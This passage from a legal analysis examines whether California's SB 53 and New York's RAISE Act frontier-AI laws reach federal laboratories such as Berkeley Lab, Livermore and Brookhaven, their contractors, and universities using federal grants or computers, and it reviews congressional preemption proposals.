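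| Brookhaven | Brookhaven Science Associates, a company formed by the nonprofit Battelle and SUNY's research foundation | Yes | Intergovernmental immunity |

In a case about the Berkeley laboratory, a court might never reach the federal question. UC would first argue that "person" does not include the university, and the laboratory's work looks more like research than like the loan in the 1976 usury case. If that argument failed, UC could claim a federal contractor's protection.

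Livermore's operator can't use the first argument because it is a private company, and a public university's share in the business probably doesn't change that. In *Wells*, the charter schools' operators were covered even though they ran part of the public school system. Livermore also has one of the few public machines large enough to train a frontier model, so it may be the most realistic test of SB 53 at a federal laboratory.

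Brookhaven's contractor is also a company, so it could not use New York's research exemption for colleges and universities. If scientists from SUNY's Stony Brook campus worked on a model with Brookhaven staff, the university would probably have no duties, but the contractor might.

If a state has given the federal government jurisdiction over a laboratory's site, state laws passed afterward generally do not apply there unless Congress allows it. This argument for exemption would be weak for Berkeley Lab, which stands on land that UC owns, and for any laboratory that trained its model on rented chips in a commercial data center.

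### Could a laboratory make UC a large frontier developer?

UC passes the $500 million threshold even without a laboratory's revenue. The laboratory's staff matter more, because their work could give UC its first frontier model.

Berkeley Lab's director works for UC. In May 2026 a committee of the Regents backed Katherine Yelick for the post at a salary of $825,000. The Energy Department decides how much of the salary it will allow as a contract expense, and UC pays the rest from the fee it earns for running the laboratory (Regents of the University of California, *Governance Committee*, 2026).

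If UC employees at Berkeley Lab trained a frontier model, the Regents would therefore be the developer, and would count as a large developer if SB 53 covers UC. This would not add duties to every AI project at UC, because the framework has to cover only frontier models.

The Regents' computing total could also combine work at the laboratory with work on a campus. Suppose UC Berkeley used 4 × 10^25 operations to train a model and Berkeley Lab then used 7 × 10^25 to develop it further. The Regents govern both, so they would have used all 1.1 × 10^26 operations and could not argue that they had used too little computing to be a frontier developer. Two separate institutions could each make that argument.

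Livermore's staff work for the company that operates the lab, so a model they trained would not make UC the developer. UC's revenue could still be added to the company's if UC controlled the company and was itself a "person." If UC and Bechtel shared control so that neither could direct the company alone, there would be a good argument for counting neither partner's revenue.

The company might still count as large. Livermore spends more than $2 billion a year, nearly all of it federal money. Its contractor is far above the threshold if "gross revenues" includes the costs that the department reimburses, but could fall below it if only the contractor's fee counts. The same question arises for Brookhaven's contractor, because that laboratory spends more than $600 million a year. Neither law specifies how to treat money that passes through a contractor, although "gross" suggests that a court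 should not deduct expenses.

### SB 53's exception for federal contracts

Under section 5(d) of SB 53, in AGORA's *California Senate Bill 53* (2025), the act does not apply "to the extent that it strictly conflicts" with a contract between a federal government entity and a frontier developer. This exception could help the operators of the Berkeley and Livermore laboratories, which have contracts with the Energy Department, but each part of its wording narrows it.

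"Strictly" suggests that the developer must be unable to follow both the act and the contract. A contract that forbade Livermore to reveal a model's existence would strictly conflict with a duty to publish a report on that model. A contract that only made the Energy Department responsible for safety would not, because the contractor could answer to the department and still file reports with the state. "To the extent" means a conflict over one duty leaves the others in place.

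The department's standard terms require laboratory contractors to obey applicable state laws. The word "applicable" leaves the constitutional question open, but a contractor could hardly argue that a general promise to obey state law conflicts with SB 53.

The exception gives the federal government a simple way to protect a laboratory. The department and its contractor could agree to a term that forbids disclosures to California about a particular model. SB 53 would then not require those disclosures, and no court would have to decide whether intergovernmental immunity applied. The act does not require the contract to predate the model or the law.

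Under another provision, SB 53 does not apply where federal law preempts (overrides) it. That provision has little independent effect because the Supremacy Clause already requires this result.

The New York State Senate's text of the RAISE Act has neither a preemption clause nor a contract clause. The lack of a preemption clause makes no difference, but the lack of a contract clause could matter, because a private contract term does not automatically override a state law. Brookhaven's contractor would have to show that enforcing the RAISE Act would control federal operations or conflict with federal law, while Livermore's contractor, under California's law, might only have to point to its contract.

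### Secrets and "lawful activity of the federal government"

Both laws exclude "lawful activity of the federal government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk. This exclusion matters most for Livermore, which maintains nuclear weapons for the United States. Without it, some of the laboratory's ordinary work would fit the definition.

The exclusion concerns a type of risk, so it does not exempt a federal developer or a contractor from the law. A contractor that deployed a frontier model would still have to publish a transparency report. A large developer's framework would still have to address the risk of a foreign government stealing the model and using it to build a weapon, because the theft would not be lawful federal activity.

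It is less clear whether a contractor's work counts as activity "of the federal government." Simulating a weapon on the government's orders probably counts, but selling access to a model that the contractor developed partly for its own benefit probably does not.

Both laws let developers redact published documents to protect national security or comply with federal law, but developers must describe the kind of information they removed and explain why, as far as security allows. The redaction clauses do not mention the incident reports and internal risk summaries that developers send privately to the state. If those contained classified information, protection would have to come from federal secrecy laws.

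Each state can accept a federal incident-reporting system in place of its own if the federal rules are at least substantially equivalent. New York would still require the developer to send its office a copy of each report when filing it with the federal government. California does not require this, which might make its version easier for a weapons laboratory to use.

### Federal grants and computer time

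Federal research funding alone does not make a university a federal contractor in this sense. If Stanford trained a frontier model with a National Science Foundation grant, Stanford would choose the project, employ the researchers and keep the model. SB 53 would raise the cost of federally supported research, but it would not control a federal operation.

Using a federal computer would do little to change a university's obligations under state law. If Stanford trained a model on Aurora, the Energy Department's supercomputer in Illinois, Stanford would still be the developer. California could require Stanford to report on the model without telling Aurora's operators how to run it. But a state order to shut down Aurora or hand over its records would again raise the question of whether a state can regulate a federal laboratory.

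The federal-contract clause would rarely help such a university. It covers contracts with a "federal government entity," but outside researchers at a national laboratory normally sign a user agreement with the operating contractor. A grant agreement is with a federal agency, but federal law distinguishes grants from contracts, and a court might do the same. Even if the clause applied, it would help Stanford only if a term of the agreement strictly conflicted with SB 53.

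A university has a better argument for immunity when a federal agency orders a model for its own use. If the Defense Department hired Stanford to train a classified model, Stanford would be doing federal work under a federal contract, much as Livermore's operator does. Stanford could therefore be immune from some duties for that model but have no immunity for one it trained with a research grant.

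Federal funding also does not make a state university's computer federal. The National Science Foundation paid for Horizon, but the University of Texas runs it. If the university trained a frontier model there for its own research, it would rely mainly on the defenses available to a state body.

### Attempts to override state AI laws

Congress could settle many of these questions by replacing the state laws, but it has not passed any of the proposals below.

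President Trump's executive order of December 2025 directed the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court, and called for federal legislation to override them. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. The order said the proposed legislation should exempt otherwise lawful state rules on AI computing infrastructure and on the state government's own purchase and use of AI. A law with these exemptions would probably let California set rules for CalCompute even if the state could no longer regulate private developers.

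In June 2026 Representatives Jay Obernolte, a Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat, released a draft bill that would block, for three years, state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models, but not laws on using or deploying them. SB 53 contains both kinds of rule. It requires transparency reports when a developer deploys a model, and incident reports whether or not the model is deployed. However, according to Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026), Trahan's office said in a document that the bill would "federalize" the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. State attorneys general could enforce the new federal standards.

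The draft's main duties would apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in gross revenue, the same threshold as in the state laws. UC would meet that threshold if the federal definition of "developer" included public universities. The maximum penalty would be $1 million a day, so a long violation could cost much more than under SB 53.

Obernolte and Representative Scott Franklin followed the draft with a formal bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. It would set uniform national standards, with duties that vary by developer size, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). Franklin said it focused on "the handful of companies" building the most advanced models, which suggests the sponsors were not thinking about universities. The bill will expire when Congress ends on 3 January 2027 unless it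 becomes law first.

Senate negotiators were working on a stricter proposal in September. It would require developers to design their products to prevent catastrophic risks, let the government block the release of unsafe models, and override state AI laws. Stan (2026), in *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models*, reported that the senators had not published a text, so it was unknown how the proposal would treat public universities and state computers.

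House proposals from November 2026 would instead keep stronger state rules in place. If one passed, a federal minimum would apply alongside SB 53 and the RAISE Act, and the dispute over the word "person" would continue.

A federal law that replaced the state laws might not end that dispute either. In *Vermont Agency of Natural Resources v. United States ex rel. Stevens* (2000), the US Supreme Court presumed that "person" in a federal statute does not include a state. If Congress copied the states' definition of a frontier developer without mentioning public universities, UC could make much the same argument against the federal law as against SB 53. Congress could avoid the dispute by naming public universities and laboratory contractors in the law, and it has the power to regulate both.
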